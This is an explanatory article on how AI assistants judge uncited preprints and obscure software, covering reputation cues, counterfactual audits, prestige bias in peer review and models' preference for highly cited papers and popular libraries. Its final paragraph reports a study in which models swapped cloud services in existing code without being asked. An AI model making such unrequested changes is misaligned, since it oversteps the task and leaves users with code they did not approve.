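# How AI assistants judge obscure and unreviewed research: reputation, citations and reading

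## How an AI assistant comes to judge a piece of work

People now ask AI assistants whether a piece of research is any good. An assistant here means a large language model that someone uses through a chat window, a search service or an agent that carries out tasks on its own. Often the work has not been vetted in any other way. A preprint is a paper made public before or without peer review, and many preprints attract few readers. A preprint, small software project or unpublished idea is obscure if it has few or no citations, reviews, users or known authors, whatever its quality.

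A user might paste a link to an uncited preprint by an author unknown in the field and ask whether it is worth reading. The assistant replies that the idea is interesting, the evaluation looks thin and a skim would do. It could have based that reply on a careful reading, or on the title, the lack of citations and a general impression of papers by unknown authors, and the user has no easy way to tell which.

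### Memory, reputation and text

An AI assistant can judge a piece of work using what the model retains from training, any information about the work's standing in the prompt or search results, and the text itself.

What a model remembers from training can matter even when nobody tells it who wrote a paper. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, removed the authors' names from ten recent papers in the journal *PNAS* and found that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, could still identify the real authors of six. The model had no internet access, and the published versions had come out after its training data ended, but it could recognise the work from earlier working papers and press coverage. A model will have seen hardly anything about an uncited preprint by an unknown author, and nothing if the preprint appeared after training. It then has only its general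 knowledge of the topic, the usual methods, and the names and laboratories that tend to appear in good work.

A reputation cue is information about a work's standing rather than its content. The usual cues for papers are author, institution, venue and citation count, while software projects have stars awarded by users. These cues can appear without the user typing them, since a paper's first page normally lists names and affiliations, and search tools add more. *Scholar Labs Early Review*, by the librarian who blogs as aarontay, describes how Google's AI search for scholarly papers displays citation counts beside its results. Each result also names the hosting site, according to a Google spokesperson quoted in drwebdomain.blog's *AI + Google Scholar* (2025), so a user can see whether a paper is on a preprint server or a publisher's site. What a user sees may differ from what the model receives.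 But when the cues do reach the model, they can combine with its memory to form a popularity prior, the quality an assistant expects of a work before it weighs the content.

Pasting a link to a paper doesn't guarantee that the assistant will read the full text. Google's spokesperson said that Scholar Labs explains a paper from the full text "if available". The research agent in *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (2026) looks for a full copy in several places and uses the abstract and title if it finds none. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarCatalyst*, tested a "deep research" agent whose "read" command returned a title and an abstract. A screening prompt in *Scientist World* (2026) asks a model to rate a paper's research quality from 0 to 100 on roughly its first 15,000 characters, which in a long paper may end before the results begin. These shortcuts have a practical reason, which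 is that reading every retrieved paper in full would fill the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. But *AppliedScientist* (2026) found that abstracts were often too short to judge a competing method by, so its AI reviewer hands such papers to a helper model and asks it questions. The same model, given the same request, may therefore judge a paper with or without reading it, depending on the software around the model and on whether a paywall blocks the full text.

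There is little evidence so far that AI assistants judge papers better when they read more of the text. When Kim and colleagues let a search agent read introductions, methods sections or longer stretches of the papers it found, its results barely improved. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, notes that full texts have not brought models' scores closer to those of human experts. In Thelwall's own comparison of 73,489 articles from 15 health and life sciences journals, full text raised the average score from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, from 2.46 to 2.61 on a four-point scale. The journals' average scores with and without full text were still almost perfectly correlated (0.99).

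An abstract may do so well because it holds the main claims, while the rest of a long document distracts the model. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) suggests that the choice of input may make only a minor difference, and that models may concentrate on the beginning and end of a long text anyway. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) raises a more worrying possibility, that models pick up on attributes that have nothing to do with quality. Wording may be one such attribute. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers revised the presentation of more than 500 preprints without changing the methods or results, and AI reviewers' scores rose.

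Thelwall's articles had also all been published, so referees had already had a chance to object if an abstract claimed more than the paper delivered. No referee has checked the preprint the user linked to, so an assistant that reads only the abstract has just the author's word on whether the paper delivers what it claims, which is what the user wants to know.

### Finding, choosing, scoring and predicting

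The question "Is it worth reading?" also covers several different tasks. An assistant may have to find works, choose among them, score a single work, or predict how often others will cite it. An assistant that is good at one of these tasks may not be good at the others.

When a user asks a question without linking to a paper, the assistant has to find relevant work first. Kim and colleagues asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had helped, or could have helped, their own recent computer science projects, then had search systems look for those papers among about 191,000. An ordinary search by similarity of meaning placed 48% of them in its top 20. Agents that wrote their own queries and used that same search as a tool managed 42%, and an agent built on the much newer Claude Fable 5.1 reached 51%. The collection contained only papers that the projects had cited and others with at least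 one citation, so the systems could not have found a paper that nobody had cited, however relevant it was. That was a reasonable way to build a test, but a search service that filtered its index in the same way would exclude an uncited preprint before any model had judged it.

An assistant can find the right papers and still fail to choose them. Kim and colleagues' two main agents were built on older models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Of the helpful papers that the similarity search ranked in its top 100, the GPT-4.1 agent kept only 57% in its own top 20, and the o3 agent only 48%. In one run, the o3 agent's first search returned two of the right papers, in first and fifth place, but its final list included neither. A user who sees only the final list cannot know whether a missing paper was never found or was found and dropped.

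Scoring means judging one work without comparing it to another. Thelwall used a prompt typical of research on the subject, in which the model writes short reports on an article's rigour, originality and significance, then gives an overall score from 1\* (nationally relevant) to 4\* (world leading). Thelwall ran each prompt five times and averaged the results, because a model's score for the same article varies from run to run.

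A model can show no preference when it scores works one at a time but a clear one when it has to choose between them. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) reports this pattern in a different academic decision. Five models played a professor who receives an emailed request for an article, a dataset or a CV. Every model approved every request, regardless of the country it came from. Preferences appeared only when the professor could help just one of two people, and for some models the order of the two options also mattered. An assistant might likewise call each of ten preprints "promising" but still recommend the one from the famous laboratory whenever someone asks for just one.

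Predicting a paper's citations means predicting what other researchers will do. If they cite famous authors more readily, the author's name improves the prediction even when it has no effect on the paper's quality. A good predictor of citations may therefore be a poor judge of quality. If a user asks whether a paper is good and the assistant instead estimates whether it will be cited, without saying so, it will mark down authors for being unknown.

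### What people do when they can see the name

Human readers also rely on authors' names, and they are the standard for judging AI assistants. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton drew on interviews with Nobel laureates who said that well-known scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown ones too little for comparable work. He named the pattern after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. The effect also applies to attention, because scientists had more papers than they could read and looked for hints about which deserved their time. Merton cites a study of psychologists in which the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23% of decisions about which articles to read. He also retells a story in which a committee rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh when his name had come off the manuscript,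 then found merit in it after learning who had written it. Merton acknowledged that he had little more than anecdotes about how editors and referees behaved.

For *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) took twelve articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments, replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted each one to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Editors or reviewers recognised three of them. The other nine went through review, and the journals rejected eight, often for "serious methodological flaws".

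This famous result is hard to interpret. Peters and Ceci did not resubmit a matching set of papers under the original names, so the study cannot separate the effect of prestige from inconsistency among referees. The journals also rejected about 80% of submissions. If they had chosen at random at that rate, they would still have rejected about seven of the nine papers.

In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested how seeing authors and affiliations affected reviews at a computer science conference. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and gave each paper two reviewers from each. One group saw authors and affiliations, while the other was blinded, meaning that these reputation cues were hidden. Seeing them multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and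 2.10 for papers from a top company. For a paper with a 50% chance of a positive review under blinding, these increases would raise the chance to about 62%, 61% and 68%, respectively.

Tomkins and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their experiment. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see authors' names bid for 22% fewer papers and favoured top institutions. The two groups may therefore have reviewed the same paper for different reasons. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, later showed that the experiment's set-up and statistical test could indicate bias where there was none.

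*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided the bidding problem by using a single manuscript. Two of the study's authors, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written it. Smith was a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. They worked at the same institute and kept the paper off the internet until the data were in. A finance journal invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. The main comparison rests on 313 reports from people whose invitation named no author. Among these reviewers, 22.6% of those who then saw Smith's name on the manuscript recommended rejection, compared with 48.2% of those who saw no name and 65.4% of those who saw Inoua's. Comparison with the anonymous version shows a bonus for the laureate and a separate penalty for the newcomer. Names also affected whether people agreed to review the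 paper. Of those who replied, 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua.

These very large effects come from one paper and one extreme contrast in fame, so they should not stand for peer review in general. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias* (2021) reports an experiment in which 4,147 scientists rated abstracts, and the authors' country and institution made little difference to the ratings. A Nobel laureate's name is a much stronger signal than a university's, and an abstract gives readers less to judge than a manuscript does. The effect of prestige on human readers probably varies a great deal with the setting.

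### Counterfactual audits

The same logic can be used to test a model. A counterfactual audit keeps a work's content fixed, changes only its reputation cues and measures how the model's verdict changes.

*Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024) found that ChatGPT's quality scores rose with citation counts in every field it examined. This correlation does not show what the scores were based on. They may reflect the quality of the work, which the citing researchers also recognised. They may instead reflect information the model retained about which papers were famous, or topics and phrasing that also attract citations.

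An audit can separate the effect of reputation from the effect of content. Suppose an assistant gives papers from famous laboratories an average of 7.5 out of 10 and papers from unknown ones 6.0. When an experimenter puts unknown names on the famous laboratories' papers and changes nothing else, the average falls to 7.2. The names therefore account for 0.3 of the original 1.5-point gap, and some difference in the papers themselves accounts for the other 1.2. More formally, let V(c, r) be the average score for content c with reputation cues r. The audit measures V(c, famous) − V(c, unknown) for the same c, so content cannot explain the difference. A comparison between different papers changes both c and r, so it cannot separate their effects.

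In studies of hiring, researchers send employers applications that differ only in the name. This method suits models better than people, because a model that keeps no memory between requests has no record of earlier copies, whereas an employer would notice the same CV arriving fifty times. Howell and colleagues applied it to research papers and found that the author's name and university shifted the model's verdicts. They crossed 40 invented names with four universities and ten papers, and ran every combination 50 times to average out the model's variation between runs, which gave 80,000 responses to each of their five prompts.

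Hiding the author line in an audit doesn't conceal who wrote a paper if the model recognises it, so Howell and colleagues reworked titles and abstracts until GPT-4o-mini could no longer identify the authors. When an audit asks the model to choose between two works, the experimenter also has to swap their order, because a tendency to pick the first option may otherwise look like a preference for prestige.

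Swapping author names cannot show whether an assistant's verdict depends on the text. An assistant that gave every manuscript seven out of ten would pass the audit perfectly, since no name would ever change its score, but it would be useless to the person with the uncited preprint. An experimenter also has to leave the author line alone, put a serious error in the proof or the results, and see whether the verdict falls.

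## When reputation is good evidence of quality

A counterfactual audit can show that a famous name raises the score a model gives a paper, but not that the increase is a mistake. Some authors usually do better work than others, so an author's name is some evidence of a paper's quality. Readers who can't check an argument have good reason to consider who made it and who else has accepted it.

### The case for deference

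Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias or financial interest, and track record. A novice can use the last four without following the technical dispute. The arguments may help only indirectly, since someone who can't judge the premises may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves them unanswered. Goldman warned against reading much into a quick, smooth reply, because a skilled debater can produce one without knowing more.

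He thought track records might be the best evidence of all. Most people cannot work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date a century from now, but anyone there on the day can see whether the prediction was right. A person who keeps getting such predictions right probably has real expertise, and probably passes some of it on to students. Credentials can therefore be evidence of expertise even for someone who has never checked a prediction.

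Reputation can also be evidence about things a paper leaves out. Heesen (2017), in *When journal editors play favorites*, points out that readers of laboratory science have to trust that the authors ran the experiment as described and took the many small precautions that no paper has room to list. The laboratory's name is evidence of whether they did. Heesen argues that the name should add nothing in mathematics, where the paper is the whole contribution and a competent reader can check every step.

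There is evidence that an author's record can add to what expert readers find in a paper. *What do Editors Maximize?* (Card and DellaVigna, 2017) examines about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Among papers that referees had rated similarly, those by authors with eight recent publications in major journals received two to three times as many citations as those by authors with none.

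Fame alone could attract those extra citations. Card and DellaVigna therefore showed economists pairs of published papers, one by prolific authors and one by less prolific authors, and asked how many citations each deserved relative to the other. On average, the respondents would have cut the prolific authors' relative citations by only 2%, with a standard error of 5%. Card and DellaVigna concluded that referees and editors had been holding prolific authors to a higher standard, the opposite of the favouritism that Merton described. However, respondents saw the real citation counts while answering and may have stayed close to them, which weakens the survey as evidence.

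### Screening off

Readers have less reason to defer to reputation when they can assess the argument themselves. In *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. If neither gives a reason, it makes sense to believe the geologist. But if both present equally good technical cases, with references that check out, a listener who understands the material has little reason to prefer the geologist.

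Yudkowsky explains this with a garden sprinkler. When the sprinkler is running, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who also knows that the sprinkler is on should put it at 90%, just as they would without knowing the time, because the time mattered only as a clue to whether the sprinkler was on. In probability terms, knowing that the sprinkler is on "screens off" the time.

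An expert's opinion can work in the same way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments persuade experts. An expert's belief is therefore a clue that good arguments exist. A reader who has the arguments in full no longer needs the clue:

P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

This equation describes an ideal reader. Yudkowsky concedes that authority always carries some weight, because an experienced researcher is more likely to know of evidence against the claim and may judge a step by intuitions that took decades to form. In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson objected that people seldom present a full technical case to an audience able to follow it, and that the arguments they present are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people usually give authority too much weight when they can assess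 part of the argument. Seventeen years later, another commenter argued that people can also give it too little weight, because popular cranks do well with audiences who wrongly believe they can follow everything, and a partial check may miss the one flaw that ruins an argument.

An author's reputation is therefore less useful the more of the argument the reader has and understands. It may still help an assistant that has seen only an abstract, which contains little of the argument, but it adds almost nothing once the assistant has correctly worked through a complete proof.

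### How much weight to give each

Most cases fall between those two, and a simple rule gives the right balance. Suppose that a paper has a true quality on a scale from 0 to 100, and that a reader has two estimates of it, one from reputation and one from reading. Let a be the typical error of the reputation estimate and b the typical error of the reading estimate (strictly, the standard deviations of the errors). The reader combines them in a weighted average:

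Estimate = w × reputation signal + (1 − w) × reading signal

If the two errors are independent, the variance of the combined error is w²a² + (1 − w)²b². This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which happens when wa² = (1 − w)b². Solving for w gives

w = b² / (a² + b²) = (1/a²) / (1/a² + 1/b²)

Each signal's weight is proportional to one over its squared error, so halving the error quadruples the weight. The table combines a reputation estimate that has a typical error of 15 points with readings of different quality. In each row, the score is 50 based on reputation and 80 based on reading.

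| Typical error of reading (b) | Weight on reputation (w) | Combined estimate | Typical error of combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.10 | 77 | 4.7 points |
| 10 points | 0.31 | 71 | 8.3 points |
| 30 points | 0.80 | 56 | 13.4 points |

Readers should mostly defer to reputation unless they read carefully, in which case they should mostly trust their own reading. Considering reputation as well reduces a careful reader's typical error only from 5 points to 4.7.

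The rule assumes that the errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed. The errors aren't independent if a reader sees a famous name first and then reads more generously, because the reader's judgment then shares some of the reputation's error. With a = 15, b = 10 and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the best weight on reputation drops from 0.31 to 0.14, and using reputation reduces the typical error only from 10 points to 9.8. The errors are unbiased if neither signal is too high or too low on average. If both signals overrate work from rich universities, no choice of weights will remove that bias.

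Normally distributed errors follow a bell curve, with small errors common and huge ones very rare. If the errors aren't normally distributed, these are still the best weights for an average, but averaging may be the wrong method. For example, a reader who finds a fatal error in a proof should not judge the proof less harshly because its author is usually careful.

The hardest part in practice is knowing how good an author's record is and how reliable the reviewer is. In *No Peeking*, Ballantyne and Celniker (2024) consider an author whose past papers were good 95% of the time, and a reviewer who tells good papers from bad less reliably than that. They grant that the reviewer would do better to trust the record, but doubt that reviewers can recognise such cases. Authors change topics, methods and collaborators, and some lower their standards after promotion. The public record also leaves out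 most of their failed projects.

Ballantyne and Celniker also cite a study of submissions to a conference on judgment and decision making. Reviewers who could see names favoured senior coauthors and marked down Asian authors. Their scores were no better than blinded reviewers' at predicting expert ratings of quality, attendance at the talks or later publication. This suggests that people who see a name often use it badly. It doesn't contradict Card and DellaVigna's result, because a publication record may hold information that reviewers fail to infer from a name.

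### Missing, repeated and outdated evidence

Treating a missing reputation as a bad one is one of several mistakes that the weighting rule helps identify. In Heesen's model of a journal, an editor who knows an author starts from the usual quality of that author's work. An editor who doesn't know the author starts from the average for the field, with more uncertainty, and so should rely more on the reviewer's report.

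Suppose papers in a field score 50 on average, and a typical paper differs from that by 20 points. If reading a paper suggests a score of 80, with a typical error of 10, the combined estimate is 74. If the reader instead treats the unknown author like one with a known record of weak work, averaging, say, 30 with a typical error of 15, the estimate falls to 65, so the author loses nine points for being unknown. Human reviewers may do something like this. In the experiment by Huber and colleagues, reviewers rejected a manuscript more often when it carried the newcomer's name than when it carried no name.

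The right average depends on which evidence is missing and why. A week-old preprint has no citations because nobody has had time to cite it, so its citation count is almost no evidence about its quality. Researchers in a busy field have had time to cite a ten-year-old paper, so a count of zero is some evidence against it, though possibly nobody has read it.

Another mistake is to count one signal twice. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, however reliable the guru is. Suppose that a reader recommends 60% of good papers and 20% of bad ones, and that a paper has an even chance of being good. One recommendation raises that chance to 75%. A second raises it to 90% if it comes from an equally reliable reader who judged the paper independently, but leaves it at 75% if the second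 reader only repeats the first.

Goldman shows that the second reader need not be a perfect copy for this to happen. Let X and Y stand for the first and second readers' recommendations. Y adds nothing if

P(Y | X, paper is good) = P(Y | X, paper is bad)

This equation holds for a follower who repeats 40% of the first reader's recommendations regardless of quality. It doesn't hold for someone who hears the first reader's reasons and looks for flaws in them, so that person's agreement is some evidence of quality.

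If researchers cite a paper because its author is famous, the citation count partly reflects that fame. An assistant might treat fame and citations as independent signals, each with a typical error of 15, and combine them with a reading of the paper that has a typical error of 10. It would then put 47% of the weight on reputation, meaning fame and citations together. If the citations add no information beyond the author's fame, reputation should still get 31%.

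Readers should also give reputation less weight as they get better at judging papers. A reader whose typical error falls from 10 points to 5 should cut the weight on reputation from 0.31 to 0.10. Keeping the old weight would give the combined estimate a typical error of 5.8 points, which is worse than ignoring reputation. This matters for AI assistants because a new model may read papers better than its predecessor while the software around it still ranks results by citations.

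Judging a paper by reading it can also become less reliable if the reader depends on signs of quality that no longer work, such as complex prose. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of AI writing in the abstracts of about 2.1 million preprints. More complex prose was associated with a higher chance of reaching a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without those signs, but a lower chance among papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern.

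Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing may rely more on authors' pedigree and affiliation. The rule supports doing so only for readers who have no better way to judge a paper. Those who can check the methods should do that instead, because relying more on reputation doesn't correct the mistake of taking polish for substance.

### Accuracy, fairness and the good of a field

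Even if deference makes individual estimates more accurate, it may be unfair to authors. Heesen considers an editor who only wants to publish the best papers and whose acquaintances are no better than anyone else on average. At any journal that accepts fewer than half of its submissions, this editor will accept acquaintances' papers at a higher rate, and those papers will be better on average than the accepted papers by strangers. This is because the editor knows which acquaintances usually do excellent work, but when a stranger's paper gets a glowing review, the editor estimates that it is closer to average than the review suggests.

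McCutcheon (2020), in *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review*, gives a numerical example of a simple version of this model. The field's average quality is 0, and the editor accepts papers with an expected quality above 2. An author whose work usually rates 2 needs a review score above 2 if the editor knows that record, and above 3 otherwise. The editor accepts 5.1% of papers by known authors and 4.2% by unknown ones.

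Heesen regards this as an injustice to strong authors whom the editor doesn't know, and recommends hiding names from editors as well as reviewers. If the standard for acceptance stays the same, this removes the known author's advantage without raising an unknown author's chances, so that papers of equal quality have equal chances. The journal then publishes slightly weaker papers, unless the editor was also prejudiced against some group of authors, in which case hiding names may improve quality as well.

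McCutcheon proposes letting reviewers see authors' names but putting more effort into reviewing unknown authors. In the example, if the editor gets two reviews for each unknown author and one for each known author, both groups have an acceptance rate of 4.2%, and their accepted papers are equally good on average. An AI assistant could do something similar by reading unfamiliar work more thoroughly, which would take far less effort than a journal needs to get a second review.

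A review procedure that is fair to each paper can still be bad for a field. Heesen and Romeijn (2019), in *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, compare an established research programme with a new one whose papers are weaker on average, perhaps because it has less money and less developed methods. The journal hides all names, and papers of equal quality have equal chances. But a larger share of the new programme's good papers are only just above the journal's standard, where a small error by a reviewer can get them rejected, so the journal rejects a larger share of them than of the established programme's good papers. A larger share of the new programme's accepted papers also fall below the standard.

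Researchers who see only what the journal publishes may then give up on the new programme before it has had time to improve. Heesen and Romeijn argue that a field needs competing approaches, including some that look weaker at first, and a reader who only wants the best estimate of each paper has no reason to protect them. The harm could be greater if many readers defer to the same assistant.

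## Naming papers and software from memory

People often ask an assistant for references on a topic, or for code that does a certain job, without naming a paper or library. An assistant that doesn't search then has nothing to read and can only name what the model remembers. Its answer will include an uncited preprint only if the model recalls that the preprint exists.

### Why models recall well-known work

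A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. Each time a paper's title appears in that text, training makes the model slightly more likely to produce the title in a similar context. A famous paper's title appears in thousands of reference lists, and in blog posts and course notes. An uncited preprint's title may appear only on the server that hosts the preprint, so the model usually can't reproduce that title from memory.

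Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 described papers that don't exist. Niimi then scored how closely each reference to a real paper matched the correct one, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The scores correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the papers' citation counts, and each tenfold increase in citations went with a rise of about 0.20 in the score.

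Niimi also fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores against the logarithm of the citation count. The curve was steepest at about 90 citations, which Niimi interprets as the point where the model begins to recall references rather than compose plausible ones. Recall became almost perfect at about 1,250 citations. These thresholds are rough, since they come from 81 references generated by one model in one field. Niimi couldn't see the training data, so used citations as a stand-in for how often a paper appeared in it. But Niimi cites more direct evidence from Kandpal and colleagues, who found that models answered questions more accurately when the training data contained more documents relevant to them.

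Below the threshold, a model may combine pieces of several real papers. When Niimi asked for papers on a method of analysing customers, GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent paper, using some real researchers' names, the start of a real paper's title and the name of a real journal.

A preprint missing from a model's list of suggestions never came up, so its absence does not mean the model compared it with the listed papers and found it worse. Asking for less famous work may not help, since little-known papers are the ones a model is most likely to get wrong or invent.

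### Which papers models suggest

*Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025) is an early test of which papers models name. The researchers hid the references in the introductions of 166 machine learning papers from four leading conferences, then asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to suggest the missing references without web search. About 64% of GPT-4's suggestions existed, and these had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers' own references. The other two models gave similar results, though those two models may have seen the papers in training.

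About 17% of all GPT-4's suggestions, including those that didn't exist, were in the paper's own reference list. More than half of the real suggestions were not in the list but had citation links to it or to other suggestions, so GPT-4 was not simply listing famous papers at random. The citation gap remained when Algaba and colleagues compared references from the same period, so GPT-4 was not just choosing older papers, which have had longer to collect citations. The gap also remained when they controlled for title length, number of authors and venue.

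Another possible explanation is that the model also produces references to obscure papers, but gets them wrong. Suppose a paper cites five works with 5,000 citations each and five with 50. A model produces references to all ten, but four of the obscure ones are too garbled to identify. The six identifiable works have a median of 5,000 citations, compared with 2,525 for all ten.

Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in a larger follow-up, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, venue and abstract of 10,000 papers from many fields, and asked for as many references as each paper had. They could match only about 43% of the 274,951 requested references to real works. They then compared the matched references with an equal number of the most cited references from each original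 paper. In the example above, those would be the top six, whose median is also 5,000, so the gap would disappear. In the real data the gap remained, so GPT-4o was adding famous works as well as losing obscure ones.

About 90% of the real works in GPT-4o's lists were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references. People already favour highly cited work, a tendency known as the Matthew effect, and this bias was stronger in GPT-4o's lists.

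Newer models still favour highly cited papers, though the size of the effect varies. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 papers on language processing, removed sentences containing citations, and asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to rewrite each sentence and supply the references. For the same type of citation, the models' choices were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as the human authors' choices. The gap was widest for citations supporting a claim and much smaller for those criticising earlier work or contrasting it with the new paper, where two of the models chose less cited papers than the human authors did.

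Liu and colleagues also found a reason people cite obscure work more often than models do. Where the researchers could trace links between authors, 7 to 10% of human citations were to the authors' own papers or those of direct collaborators, compared with 0.5 to 1.6% of the models' citations. People know about some little-cited papers because they wrote them or know someone who did. Models don't learn about obscure work this way, but they also don't favour an author's friends over equally obscure strangers.

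Human reference lists are an imperfect benchmark. A newcomer may get better advice from a model that names the standard work on a subject than from a researcher who cites a collaborator's minor paper. Favouring famous papers is a bigger problem for someone checking whether an idea is new, because the closest earlier work may be an uncited preprint.

Not every study finds the same lean. In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked models for 50 papers in each of four areas of AI and compared them with lists of important papers they had compiled. Their abstract reports that the models favoured highly cited work, but in their results the models' suggestions had fewer citations on average than the comparison papers. The researchers had chosen those papers partly by citation count, which made the comparison very demanding. They also counted any suggestion with fewer than 100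 citations as an error, so a model could not get credit for finding a good obscure paper.

### Memory as a measure of quality

If models remember influential papers better, their memory might help to identify good research. Shen, Zhao and Zhu (2026) tested a version of this idea in *LLM-Metrics*, using 549 computer science papers from 2023 and 2024. They asked 17 models multiple-choice questions about each paper's title, authors, method and venue, and scored memory by the share of right answers, with half credit for partly right ones. They compared each paper's median score across the models with its citation count in May 2026.

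The correlation was 0.15, so memory accounted for about 2% of the variation in the papers' citation ranking. It was 0.06 for papers from 2023 and 0.19 for papers from 2024. The 2024 papers had hardly any citations when the models were trained, so Shen and colleagues argue that the models were not just repeating citation counts they had seen. The models may have learned from early attention to a paper, such as online discussion, that also led to citations later.

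Even for Llama-3.2-3B, the model with the highest correlation, accuracy was a weak guide to whether a paper was uncited or highly cited. The model answered 32% of questions correctly for papers with no citations and 42% for papers with at least 500, while guessing would give 20 to 25%. If a paper is equally likely to come from either group, a right answer raises the chance that it is highly cited only from 50% to 56%. Some of the questions may not have tested memory at all. In Shen and colleagues' example of a title question, the question already contains the title, so a model could find the right option by matching the words.

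This correlation is much weaker than Niimi's 0.75, but Niimi looked at papers that GPT-4.1 had named, half of which had more than 818 citations. Shen and colleagues chose the papers themselves, and half of those had 24 citations or fewer, well below the level at which Niimi found that recall begins. They also used smaller models, with at most 72 billion parameters. A model's memory may therefore be useful for distinguishing a famous paper from a moderately known one but almost useless for comparing obscure ones.

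Neither study supports using a model's memory to measure quality, because both compared memory with citations and neither had experts assess the work. Questions about authors best separated highly cited papers from the rest, and Shen and colleagues warn that the measure may partly reflect how visible the authors are rather than merit.

### Choosing software libraries

When a user describes a programming task without specifying the tools, a model has to choose a library, which is a package of ready-made code. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks whose descriptions didn't name the library used in the reference solution, and told the models to use an outside library. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks, though more than 7,000 Python libraries each had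 over 100,000 downloads in July 2025.

That narrow range reflects the tasks, whose reference solutions used only 34 libraries. The models' use of NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, is better evidence of a habit. Twist and colleagues found that models used it in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't. Those answers aren't necessarily wrong, since a task can have several good solutions. The instruction to use an outside library may also have encouraged unnecessary choices, although the researchers found similar preferences when they varied the wording.

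They also asked the models to write the initial code for five kinds of project, 100 times each. For the database project, every model used the long-established library SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its answers. In a separate test, the models ranked the best libraries for each project, but these rankings were a poor guide to which libraries they used in their code. So if a model doesn't use a library, that is weak evidence that it would rate the library badly if asked.

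Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, used more realistic requests. They gave six models 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. The outside libraries in the answers had a median age of 95 months and a median of 6,962 stars on GitHub, the main website for sharing code.

There are good reasons to prefer such libraries. Anyone who adds a library to a program takes on its bugs and security flaws, and depends on its maintainers to fix them. People have had more chances to find problems in an old project with many users, and such a project is more likely to have clear documentation and answers to common questions. Latendresse and colleagues found that the recommended libraries typically released updates regularly and relied on few other packages, which lowers the risk of conflicts. Popularity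 can also make a library better because users report its faults, whereas more citations don't make a mathematical proof any more correct.

A model may also write better code with a library it has seen often. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) proposes that developers consider how well a given model can use a library when they choose their tools. But it also notes reports of models writing poor code with libraries that are popular among people, including calls to outdated functions. Skill with the same library also varies between models. A small project with excellent code may be a poor choice for today's assistant only because few examples of its use were online when the model was trained.

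These studies don't show whether models choose established libraries because they are reliable or because they are familiar. Either reason would lead to the same choices, since reliable libraries tend to attract users, who write the code that models learn from. The Stack Overflow questions also complicate the results because they date from 2018 to 2023, which favours older tools, and some already name a library. The median number of stars also doesn't show that models favour popular libraries more than the programmers who answer such questions do. A better test would be to give a model the documentation for two libraries that do the same job equally well, one famous and one obscure, and see whether it still chose the famous one.

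*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) summarises a study closer to that test, in which Gu and colleagues argued in 2026 that models tend to use widely adopted libraries and overlook less popular ones that do the same job. It also summarises work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that models could favour particular cloud providers and even replace services in existing code without being asked.

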